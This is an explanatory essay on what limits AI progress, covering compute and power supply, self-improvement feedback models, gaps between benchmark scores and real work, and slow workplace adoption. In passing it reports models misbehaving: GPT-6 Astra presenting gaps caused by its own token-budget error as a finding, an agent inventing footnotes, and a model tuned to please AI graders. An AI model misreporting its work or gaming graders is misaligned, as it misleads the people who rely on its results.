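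**Chips and electricity.** Scarce computing power already affects what companies build. Brockman said that OpenAI pulled back from Sora, its video generator, because it was hard to sustain a second line of models "in a world where there is limited compute". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that prices have risen in industries that supply data centres, such as memory chips. This suggests that demand has been growing faster than factories can expand.

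Electricity takes longer to add, because power plants and grid connections often need years. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 by 2030, growth of about 15% a year. If the agency is right, computing can't keep tripling annually unless chips become far more efficient or data centres shift power to AI from other uses.

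**Money.** *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, and that capacity grew by more than 200%. The newsletter Import AI gives the paper's dollar figures as $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

If spending kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about $3.2 trillion in 2028, around a tenth of the US economy in 2025. By 2030 it would reach nearly $19 trillion, more than half of the 2025 economy. So the growth rate has to fall before then, unless AI makes the economy far larger.

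Growth in computing power could slow sharply if spending stopped rising. If spending multiplies by 2.4 a year and capacity by 3, cheaper computing contributes a factor of only about 1.25. With flat spending, capacity would then double about every three years, compared with every seven or eight months now. Better algorithms would still let developers do more with each unit of computing.

Money is the input that depends most on ambition. A government or company that believed more strongly in AI could spend more, and one that lost confidence could stop spending well before its money ran out. Bolder developers could postpone this limit by a year or two but not remove it, because at this growth rate even a tenfold larger budget would delay it by only about two and a half years.

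### Could AI remove the limits by improving itself?

If AI took over AI research, it might find better algorithms fast enough to make up for scarce chips and data. People call this recursive self-improvement, though their definitions vary widely (METR, 2026). Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* distinguishes a weak form, in which a technology is a key input to making more of it, from a strong one. Weak recursion is common in industry and already happens in AI. The dispute is about whether it can become a runaway process.

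Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that it won't happen soon. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Smith lists four main arguments behind this:

- OpenAI's data show that AI can still automate only short pieces of research.
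- Each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before.
- Faster progress will require exponentially more computing and money.
- There was no sign of acceleration when he wrote in September.

A simple model shows what the multiple means. Suppose more staff and computing produce progress at a rate g₀, and each unit of progress helps to produce k further units. Those produce k² more, and so on. As long as k is below 1, the total is:

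g = g₀ × (1 + k + k² + …) = g₀ / (1 − k)

| Strength of the loop (k) | Progress compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Continues even if other inputs stop growing |

A loop that would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach a k of 1 has a k of 0.1 to 0.2, so it adds only 11% to 25% to the pace of progress.

Five weeks after Naam's essay, METR's report on Anthropic challenged his fourth argument. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. In the simple model, if the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, k is about 0.38. With the same 80% share, METR's figure of 1.4 times for all developers gives a k of 0.23, and the upper end of its range for Anthropic, 2.8 times, gives 0.51. The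 loop would then need to be only two to four times as strong to sustain itself. This rough calculation rests on a very uncertain guess, but it suggests that Naam's estimate was somewhat low, or soon became so.

The value of k can also change. While people do part of the work, they limit how much a better model can speed up the rest, and full automation would remove that limit. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that after such automation, feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Patel expects the same. Smith quotes him as saying that AIs already work about 10 times as fast as people and don't stop, so each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work per week.

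Fifty times the labour may produce far less than 50 times the progress, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily one can replace the other, known as the elasticity of substitution (σ), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If labour and computing power initially matter equally and computing power stays fixed, 50 times the labour speeds up research about 16 times when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, it speeds up research less than twice, and even unlimited labour couldn't more than double the pace.

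Whitfill and Wu fitted the data in two ways and got opposite results. Labour could largely replace computing in one fit, but not in the one that accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading models. The data therefore don't yet rule out either Patel's view or Naam's.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. With a σ of 0.5, 12 times the labour would speed up research by a factor of 1.8, close to METR's 1.9. With a σ of 2, the factor would be about 5. The comparison supports the pessimistic case, in which a shortage of computing limits progress, but the staff figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. If the true gain was 3 or 4 times, the comparison would support that case less clearly.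 Some of the gain may also appear only in later models.

METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Outsiders can't check this because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that even without a bottleneck, capability can't grow without limit by a fixed date unless the time each generation of AI takes to produce the next rapidly approaches zero. Suppose the first new generation takes six months, the second three, and each one after that half as long as the last. Infinitely many generations would then fit into a year. If training and testing always take at least a month, only about 16 fit into two years. That minimum would rule out unlimited growth by a fixed date, but progress could still be faster than exponential.

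Smith points out that in three years AI went from adding unreliably to solving problems no mathematician had been able to solve, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. So if Naam is right, developers face a limit on how fast progress can accelerate, but models may still become much more capable.

### Are the recent gains just bigger budgets?

According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has also become more expensive. They estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. On this account, a good part of the recent acceleration came from companies spending much more. If a company improves its models 1.9 times as fast but spends 2.4 times as much, each dollar buys about a fifth less progress.

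Hyperdimensional cites critics of METR's report who made the same objection, observing that Anthropic's spending on computing seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Both can be true, because a company also uses computing for experiments and to run the AI agents that help its researchers. If those agents are causing the acceleration, AI is speeding up research and the company is paying heavily for it.

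There are two good replies to Garicano and Imas. First, a "unit of progress" on an index such as the ECI has no fixed size, so a point gained today could represent a larger improvement than one gained in 2023, in which case its higher price would not indicate diminishing returns. Second, their model has to rely on years when people did most of the research. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if the supply of researchers grows fast enough, and adding AI researchers takes chips rather than decades of education. The argument therefore depends again on σ and on how long spending can keep growing.

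### Which limits have held

Bolder developers would certainly still face rising costs. Six years of data support diminishing returns in loss, memory prices have already gone up, and spending can't keep growing at 143% a year for long. Today's products also lack a dependable way to learn permanently from experience and are unreliable on work that nobody checks, but no one has shown that these two limits are permanent.

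The larger claims are still conjectures. They include LeCun's view that a system trained mainly on text can't understand the physical world, Marcus's view that only hybrid systems will generalise, and Naam's view that the feedback loop will stay too weak to sustain itself. The opposite conjecture, that automated research would quickly remove every other limit, is no better supported.

The limits that AI has overcome were mostly specific tasks: reliable arithmetic, the first two sets of ARC puzzles, software tasks longer than a few hours, and original results in mathematics. People could check the answers automatically, or nearly so, which let companies train systems directly on these tasks. The limits that have lasted longest concern how much a system learns from little experience, how well it works where feedback is slow or vague, and how much the next improvement costs. If a critic cites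 a checkable task as proof of a permanent limit, AI will probably be able to do it within a year or two.

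## Why do AI systems do worse at real work than on tests?

Most AI tests use tasks that someone can mark quickly, while a lot of paid work has no agreed right answer. The difference in results can be very large. By one estimate from November 2026, benchmark trends imply that AI should succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person about nine hours. Agents at OpenAI were that reliable only on research tasks of about 16 minutes. Much of this gap may come from differences in how time and success were measured, but a real shortfall remains, especially where the work depends on judgment or unwritten information.

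### OpenAI's record of its own researchers

OpenAI's researchers routinely give tasks to coding agents, which provides the company with a large sample of real work. In September 2026, OpenAI explained that it used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the success rates could be too high if an uncertain outcome often means a failure that nobody noticed. The time estimates are probably rougher than METR's, which are based partly on people doing the tasks.

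In November OpenAI published the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. It said the share had doubled to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and had risen from 13% to 35% between March and October for tasks of four to eight hours.

Success rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for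 communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. This effect could be large. If agents did only monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and inference code, with a 25% success rate, then an increase in monitoring from 10% to 30% of tasks would raise the overall success rate from about 30% to 41% without any improvement in the agents.

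There are signs of such a shift. In September, OpenAI named technical help and monitoring as uses that had grown notably since January, and these have the highest success rates of the specific tasks above. But researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the average success rate. Grouping the tasks by length only partly solves this problem. To measure the agents' improvement alone, OpenAI could have each new model repeat the same sample of old tasks.

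### From nine hours to 16 minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares the results that benchmarks would suggest with OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model.

The benchmark estimate uses the ECI, Epoch AI's combined index, to estimate a model's 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Among the models METR has tested, this horizon doubled with about every five extra ECI points, so a model's ECI score gives a rough horizon even if METR hasn't tested it. Naam finds that the companies' agents actually succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates are roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer. The original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100.

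The 16 minutes is already higher than OpenAI's own figures would give, because Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks set by researchers and for errors in the agents' tools. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

A rough calculation, fitting a METR-style curve to OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, gives a similar number. It uses task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

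| Month in 2026 | Success at 2–4 hours | Success at 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because his figure includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't. The 80% horizons also lie far outside the range of the two data points. The 50% horizons are closer to the data. In seven months, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. The 50% horizon therefore doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the three to four months for METR's benchmark.

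Naam argues that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing quickly. These figures support him at 80% success, but much less at 50%, where the gap is also smaller. Todd's benchmark extrapolation of 30 to 40 hours, if it refers to 50% success, is about 14 to 18 times as long as 2 hours 13 minutes.

As with METR's tasks, the 80% horizon is probably so short because failures cluster in certain kinds of work, such as inference code.

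### How much of the gap is real?

Naam concedes that METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and that an expert in the particular field might be as much as ten times as fast. If OpenAI's time estimates are for researchers who know the project, a task that METR would count as ten hours might count as one hour at OpenAI. Dividing by ten leaves gaps of 3.3 and 4.1 times. Naam replies that the gaps are far more than tenfold. That is true, but a remaining fourfold gap is only two doublings, or six to eight months at the benchmark's recent pace. However, ten is the top of the range, and no correction is needed if OpenAI's estimates are for someone new to the project.

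Impossible requests cap an agent's success rate. If 10% of requests can't succeed, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. The next table applies this to the October curve, using invented shares of impossible requests.

| Requests that can't succeed | 50% horizon on the others | 80% horizon on the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours | 26 minutes |
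| 20% | 4 hours 8 minutes | 44 minutes |

If the correction for expertise is tenfold and 20% of requests are impossible, the gap at OpenAI almost disappears. If the correction is threefold and 10% are impossible, agents still fall short by a factor of about seven. To choose between these assumptions, someone would have to check whether a capable colleague could have done a sample of the failed tasks from the same requests.

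A capable colleague would also ask what an ambiguous request meant, but under the November standard, an agent that needs even a short answer doesn't count as having succeeded on its own. If over half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours still involved an intervention, as in the September data, the 35% success rate without help would rise to at least 70% when successes with help are included. The real figure is probably lower, since agents presumably need less help now and OpenAI has changed its method.

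METR's benchmark doesn't allow human help either, so that restriction alone can't explain why agents do worse at real work. But real tasks often depend on something only the researcher knows, while benchmark tasks come with everything needed to solve them. The lack of help therefore hurts an agent's performance more on real tasks than on tests.

The standard also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an automated "research intern" for tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI meant well-defined tasks under human direction, so its claim can be true even though agents working alone fail at most tasks of four to eight hours.

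*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues more broadly that forecasts based on how long agents can work alone rely on the wrong measure, because for now AI speeds up research mainly when people and models work together and the researcher gets feedback sooner. OpenAI's staff do seem to find the agents very valuable. iXBT reports that 101 research employees surveyed would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

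These were hypothetical choices by employees of the company that makes the agents, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled, which thezvi considers unsurprising, supports the same conclusion. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania takes Naam's chart as a warning that capability graphs can mislead. That warning is fair for anyone who reads a nine-hour horizon as nine hours of work that a company no longer has to pay a person for. Naam's figures are much weaker evidence about how far AI can speed up a researcher who stays involved.

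### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI's staff tried a more direct approach, which was to give AI their own tasks and judge the results as they would a colleague's. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the first attempt, in February, when the researcher Anson Ho chose three tasks:

- Claude Code rebuilt the web interface of a complex economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions were very different from the original's.
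- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, it still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again.
- Two agents tried to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Substack, a newsletter service. One couldn't reliably copy and paste. The other moved the text but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

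The third task was the easiest for a person, but Ho thinks agents had trouble with it mainly because of the way they use a screen. On tasks that involve operating a computer visually, METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, though they grow at about the same rate. So the choice of task can produce a gap as large as Naam's, even among tests with clear answers.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that by October the experiment had grown to six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch marked each result against a list of what it would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) puts the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, at 65% on average. None of the six models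 that Hong tested in November met the employee standard either.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job, because models may have met mostly the easier criteria. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Someone who read only the conclusion would have been misled, which is worse than having no result.

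Two features of the test make AI look slightly worse than it is. First, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task that models learn to do, they can keep failing the remaining tasks while taking over more of the work. Second, human drafts also rarely go out unchanged. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would reject or revise every one of the AI results if an employee had submitted them, but Ho says his own articles usually get many comments from colleagues. Marking employees' first drafts against the same list would show how much of the missing 35% is normal for a first draft.

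### When the work depends on judgment

In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models did badly at designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, two tasks without an automatic check. The poor scoring matters because companies often ask another model to grade work that no program can check. If models are poor judges of arguments, neither training nor a second opinion from a model is likely to fix a weak argument.

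According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He said much more work is needed to understand why.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a way of testing agents on research that isn't public yet. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave these to leading agents, along with six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The original researchers reviewed the papers the agents produced and rejected both.

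The team then spent over 100 hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of results from poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to spend it.

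The agents' own reviews had already found many of the problems that the experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of doing better experiments. More encouragement might have led the agents to use more of their budget. It seems less likely to have improved their choices about what to do next, since they also ignored explicit rules about how much time to spend exploring.

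Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. But a benchmark with a fixed answer could hardly have shown that the agents had good ideas and abandoned them too soon.

### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

Results from the two best-known tests of paid work seem to contradict each other. GPT-5.2 did as well as industry experts on GDPval, and Ho thinks Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. But the much newer Claude Fable 5 matched the paid professional on only 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

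Part of the contradiction comes from reading "parity" as a perfect score. If graders like the model's work about as often as the expert's, the model still loses around half of the comparisons. The Index reports the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good, and parity on that scale is closer to 50% than to 100%. The gap to explain is therefore roughly 50% against 16%.

The briefs explain some of the remaining gap. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's point that each GDPval prompt gives the model every detail it needs. In most jobs, finding those details takes much of the time. A freelance client also needs a finished product, such as a video that plays, whereas someone comparing two reports can still prefer the one with a missing table. A reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article says that in the Index's first results,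 45.6% of failures were below professional standard and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

The type of work also differs. Many GDPval tasks end in a document or a spreadsheet, which language models handle well, while many freelance projects involve design, animation or other visual work. Scores on GDPval's public tasks are probably a little too high, since all five models Mercor tested did worse on its new tasks.

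GDPval's marking is also inexact. Under30CEO reports that human experts agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons in a sample, so a model's lead of a few points could depend on who did the marking.

OpenAI has since made a harder version, GDPval v2, from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on it while using 22% fewer output tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The test is internal, so outsiders can't repeat it. The gain also doesn't show how often the work is good enough for a customer to use.

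Scores on both GDPval and the Index have risen. GDPval is more relevant to an employer whose tasks have complete briefs and written deliverables, and the Index to one that commissions whole projects.

### What goes wrong, and where the fault lies

Missing context is probably the most common problem and the easiest to misinterpret. SemiAnalysis built a test called GDPx in which models have to find the facts themselves. In its finance task, a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the relevant facts are spread over about 2,000 files. The best model completed 12% of the work across eleven fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. GDPx tasks are also longer and harder than those in GDPval, so comparing the two tests doesn't isolate the effect of missing context. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment,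 so part of the shortfall in those fields comes from caution.

When the information a model needs isn't written down anywhere, the problem is how people use the model. Ho thinks that Opus 4.5 lacked context about his writing preferences, for example, and no amount of intelligence would have let it guess them all. In other cases the information is available but the model overlooks it, which is a fault in the model. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that in ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks, agents failed 79.5% of the time to account for someone having to pick up a child from school. The software around the model can make this better or worse. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one agent program and 38.1% in another.

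Unclear goals are a related problem. A model may have all the facts and still answer the wrong question, or too narrow a one. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives an example from its test of tax work. A client, Anna, moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The agent correctly replied that both dates would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which could be expensive if the sale fell through and she had to start again.

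A test that marks only the answer to Anna's question would give the agent full marks. But an accountant who left out the deadline would have done a poor job, so the omission is a fault of the model, and one that ordinary tests tend to miss. Surge AI sells data and tests to AI companies, so it has a reason to look for such faults, but the example is still convincing. But when a request is so vague that only the user knows what it means, the best the model can do is ask, and a test that doesn't allow questions will mark it down for failing to understand an instruction that a colleague wouldn't have understood either.

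How long it takes to check an agent's work depends mostly on the work and how people organise it. An agent with a 46% success rate saves time on a three-hour task only if the review takes less than about 83 minutes. If OpenAI's success rates for each kind of work also held for three-hour tasks, the limit would be 142 minutes for monitoring and 45 minutes for inference code. Good automatic tests can bring a review under the limit without any change to the model.

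But models can also make checking harder than it has to be. TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI often need close supervision because their work can look complete but contain mistakes that take a lot of correction.

**Automatic tests miss some qualities of good work**, and a model trained on those tests can end up lacking them. When Epoch asked for a graphic in its own style and supplied many examples, Fable 5.1 produced one too crowded with information to communicate anything clearly, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart. A program can check whether every number in a chart is right, but it can't so easily check whether a reader will understand it. A model trained on scores from such checks learns to satisfy the checks. thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted.

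People disagree about quality too, as GDPval's graders did, so a better model won't always solve the problem. An office that can't explain to a new employee what a good report looks like will have the same trouble with an agent, although the employee will usually learn from colleagues after a few months.

Tests also often separate tasks that are connected at work. Lee notes that goals can change during a project, and that one task often depends on others or on people outside the project. Errors then carry over from one step to the next. An agent that had to launch a training run, monitor it and analyse the results would complete all three without help only 16% of the time, if OpenAI's rates of 35%, 79% and 58% applied independently. A researcher who fixes each problem before the next step would still save a lot of work.

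This weakness is partly due to the test, since a benchmark made of separate tasks doesn't measure it, and partly due to the models. GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the token budget would have been harmless if it had gone back and raised the limit when runs started to come back empty. The agents in the open-ended research test also tended not to go back and revise earlier choices.

Even an agent that did every listed task well might not replace the person who used to do them, because new work often takes the place of those tasks. Ho's example is Epoch's podcast, which staff mostly prepare for by writing questions in advance. If Claude became better at writing questions, the hard part would be understanding a guest's answer during the recording and thinking of a good follow-up, which nobody had thought to list as a separate task.

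## Does slow adoption show that the technology is limited?

Employers can take years to change how they work, even when an AI system already does a task well. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries around the start of 2026. On average, 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on their productivity over the previous three years. Either the tools weren't good enough or companies hadn't learned to use them. Slow organisations explain part of the missing productivity gains, but probably less than AI companies suggest, because some of the people freest to adopt AI also gained nothing from it at first.

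### From a capability to reorganised work

A model first has to be able to do a task. Then a product has to offer that ability, people have to use the product, and someone has to reorganise work around it. Each stage can lag behind the one before.

For example, GPT-4 could write code to analyse a spreadsheet when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but most paying subscribers couldn't run that code in ChatGPT until July. More than two years later, 19% of active ChatGPT Enterprise users had still never used data analysis, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026).

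Using AI may also change very little. Suppose an analyst uses it to prepare a monthly sales report in two hours instead of two days. If managers still meet once a month to read it, the shops get new stock no sooner. The larger benefit comes only when the company lets managers check sales every day and reorder at once.

OpenAI caused the delay before July. The 19% could include people who have never heard of the tool, distrust it or have no spreadsheets, so a count of users alone can't show why adoption is slow.

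### OpenAI's case for an overhang

OpenAI reports that among ChatGPT subscribers on the $20 plan, power users (the 95th percentile) use seven times as many reasoning tokens as typical users (the median). Per message, the gap is almost threefold, so power users seem to send a little over twice as many messages and to ask harder questions. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time.

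The company's own employees used, on average, 15 times as much reasoning as the median subscriber. Comparing an average with a median exaggerates the difference, because a few heavy users pull the average up. Subscribers at the 95th percentile used seven times as much as the median subscriber. If usage follows a lognormal distribution, as such data often does, this implies that subscribers' average usage is about twice their median.

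Typical users may also have fewer tasks on which more reasoning would help. Anthropic's data on Claude Code are consistent with this, since most of the difference between novices and experts disappeared after the company controlled for the kind of work and other factors. OpenAI calls its measure an "imperfect proxy" and lists "industry mix" among the possible reasons for differences between countries.

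Subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam use the most reasoning on average. A $20 subscription costs a larger share of income there, and OpenAI acknowledges that the people who buy one may therefore be unusually keen users. That makes the ranking a poor guide to which countries get the most value from AI.

heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI, and that the company's report treats heavy use as if it were productivity. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* notes that OpenAI was reportedly considering plans that cost up to $20,000 a month.

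Simo, one of the company's executives, puts some of the responsibility on products. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, she agrees that models can do far more than most people experience, but predicts that the company that turns research into useful products will lead. If products are partly responsible, many users are behaving sensibly given what they have.

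An experiment could distinguish between these readings by training a random half of a group of typical users and comparing the work both halves produce. Some evidence suggests that ignorance matters. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, cite a 2025 study by Menkhoff in which firms that learned about AI's productivity potential became more likely to adopt it. But firms that adopt AI for this reason may still gain nothing from it.

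### The precedents of electricity and computers

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to many related innovations. Carollo and colleagues think AI appears to meet all three conditions. Earlier technologies of this kind took a long time to raise productivity.

The economist Paul David made the classic comparison between computers and electric power in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery. They didn't supply half until around 1920. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done.

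The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Builders could then put up cheaper single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work. A fault in one shaft also no longer stopped a whole floor. Owners of old factories that were still sound had little reason to rebuild them early. David estimates that the spread of these motors statistically accounts for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

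Computers seemed to follow the same path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that one could see the computer age everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". The Global Governance Institute's *The Capability Overhang* (2026) says organisations took fifteen years to catch up. But US productivity growth picked up around 1995, only eight years after Solow's remark. Companies had been buying computers since the 1950s, so the length of the lag depends heavily on when one starts counting.

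*The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) explains how a useful technology can make productivity look worse at first. A company that adopts the technology has to train staff, clean up data and design new procedures. This work is an investment, but official statistics mostly count the wages as a cost and leave out the value of what the staff create, so measured output falls relative to labour.

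An invented company has 100 workers, each of whom normally produces $100,000 a year. For one year, five of them work on reorganisation.

| Year | Workers making the product | Measured output per worker | Output per worker with the reorganisation counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| During | 95 | $95,000 | $100,000 |
| After | 100 | $110,000 | $110,000 |

Measured productivity first drops by 5%, then rises by almost 16%, although the real improvement is 10%. A plot of measured productivity over time looks like a J. Statisticians would also attribute the later gain to greater efficiency, although part of it is a return on the $500,000 of work they never recorded as investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the unrecorded investment that accompanied computers would put US productivity in 2017 about 16% above the official figure.

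In the case of AI, the hidden investment behind a J-curve could cancel out a gain of 2% or 3%, but it is too small to conceal one of 20%. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed 734 US finance executives and found that the median small firm planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $258. The invented company spent $5,000. Staff time probably matters more than subscriptions, but an hour of learning a week is only 2.5% of a 40-hour week.

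Companies also have less reason to wait with AI than they did with electricity, because most rent it, mainly through subscriptions, and don't need a new building. The precedents are selective too, since people remember the technologies that eventually succeeded. A technology at the bottom of a J-curve looks the same in the statistics as one that doesn't help much, so the precedents show only that large gains can follow a slow start.

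### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as a separate species that will act on its own and may become superintelligent. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because people and institutions have to adapt and companies have good reason to be slow with uses where errors are dangerous.

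In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the view for a period of much stronger models. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still think the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Suppose a drug needs four years of laboratory work and six years of trials. If AI cuts the laboratory work to one year, patients get the drug after seven years instead of ten. Even if discovery were instant, they would wait six years for the trials. Kapoor and colleagues treat this as the start of the analysis, and want to know whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and how regulators might work differently.

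People who expect superintelligence to transform society quickly would reply that a capable enough AI could also remove the bottlenecks, for example by designing better trials. It probably could shorten some trials. But a trial that has to show whether patients survive for five years can't finish much sooner unless regulators decide to accept other evidence.

Kapoor and colleagues put only part of the blame on organisations. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. While that gap remains, their main claim is hard to test, because a company that hesitates to give AI open-ended work may be right that the tools can't do it well. The clearest test would be to look at work that AI already does reliably but that companies still haven't reorganised.

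### METR's trials with software developers

METR came close to testing AI tools separately from the organisations that adopt them. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on projects they knew well. They chose the tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved about 20%.

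Slow organisational change can't explain that result, because no manager had to approve the tools or redesign anyone's job. Either the tools weren't good enough for this work or the developers weren't skilled enough at using them. The developers' long experience also meant AI had less to add, so the result doesn't show that newcomers to a project would have been slower with AI.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

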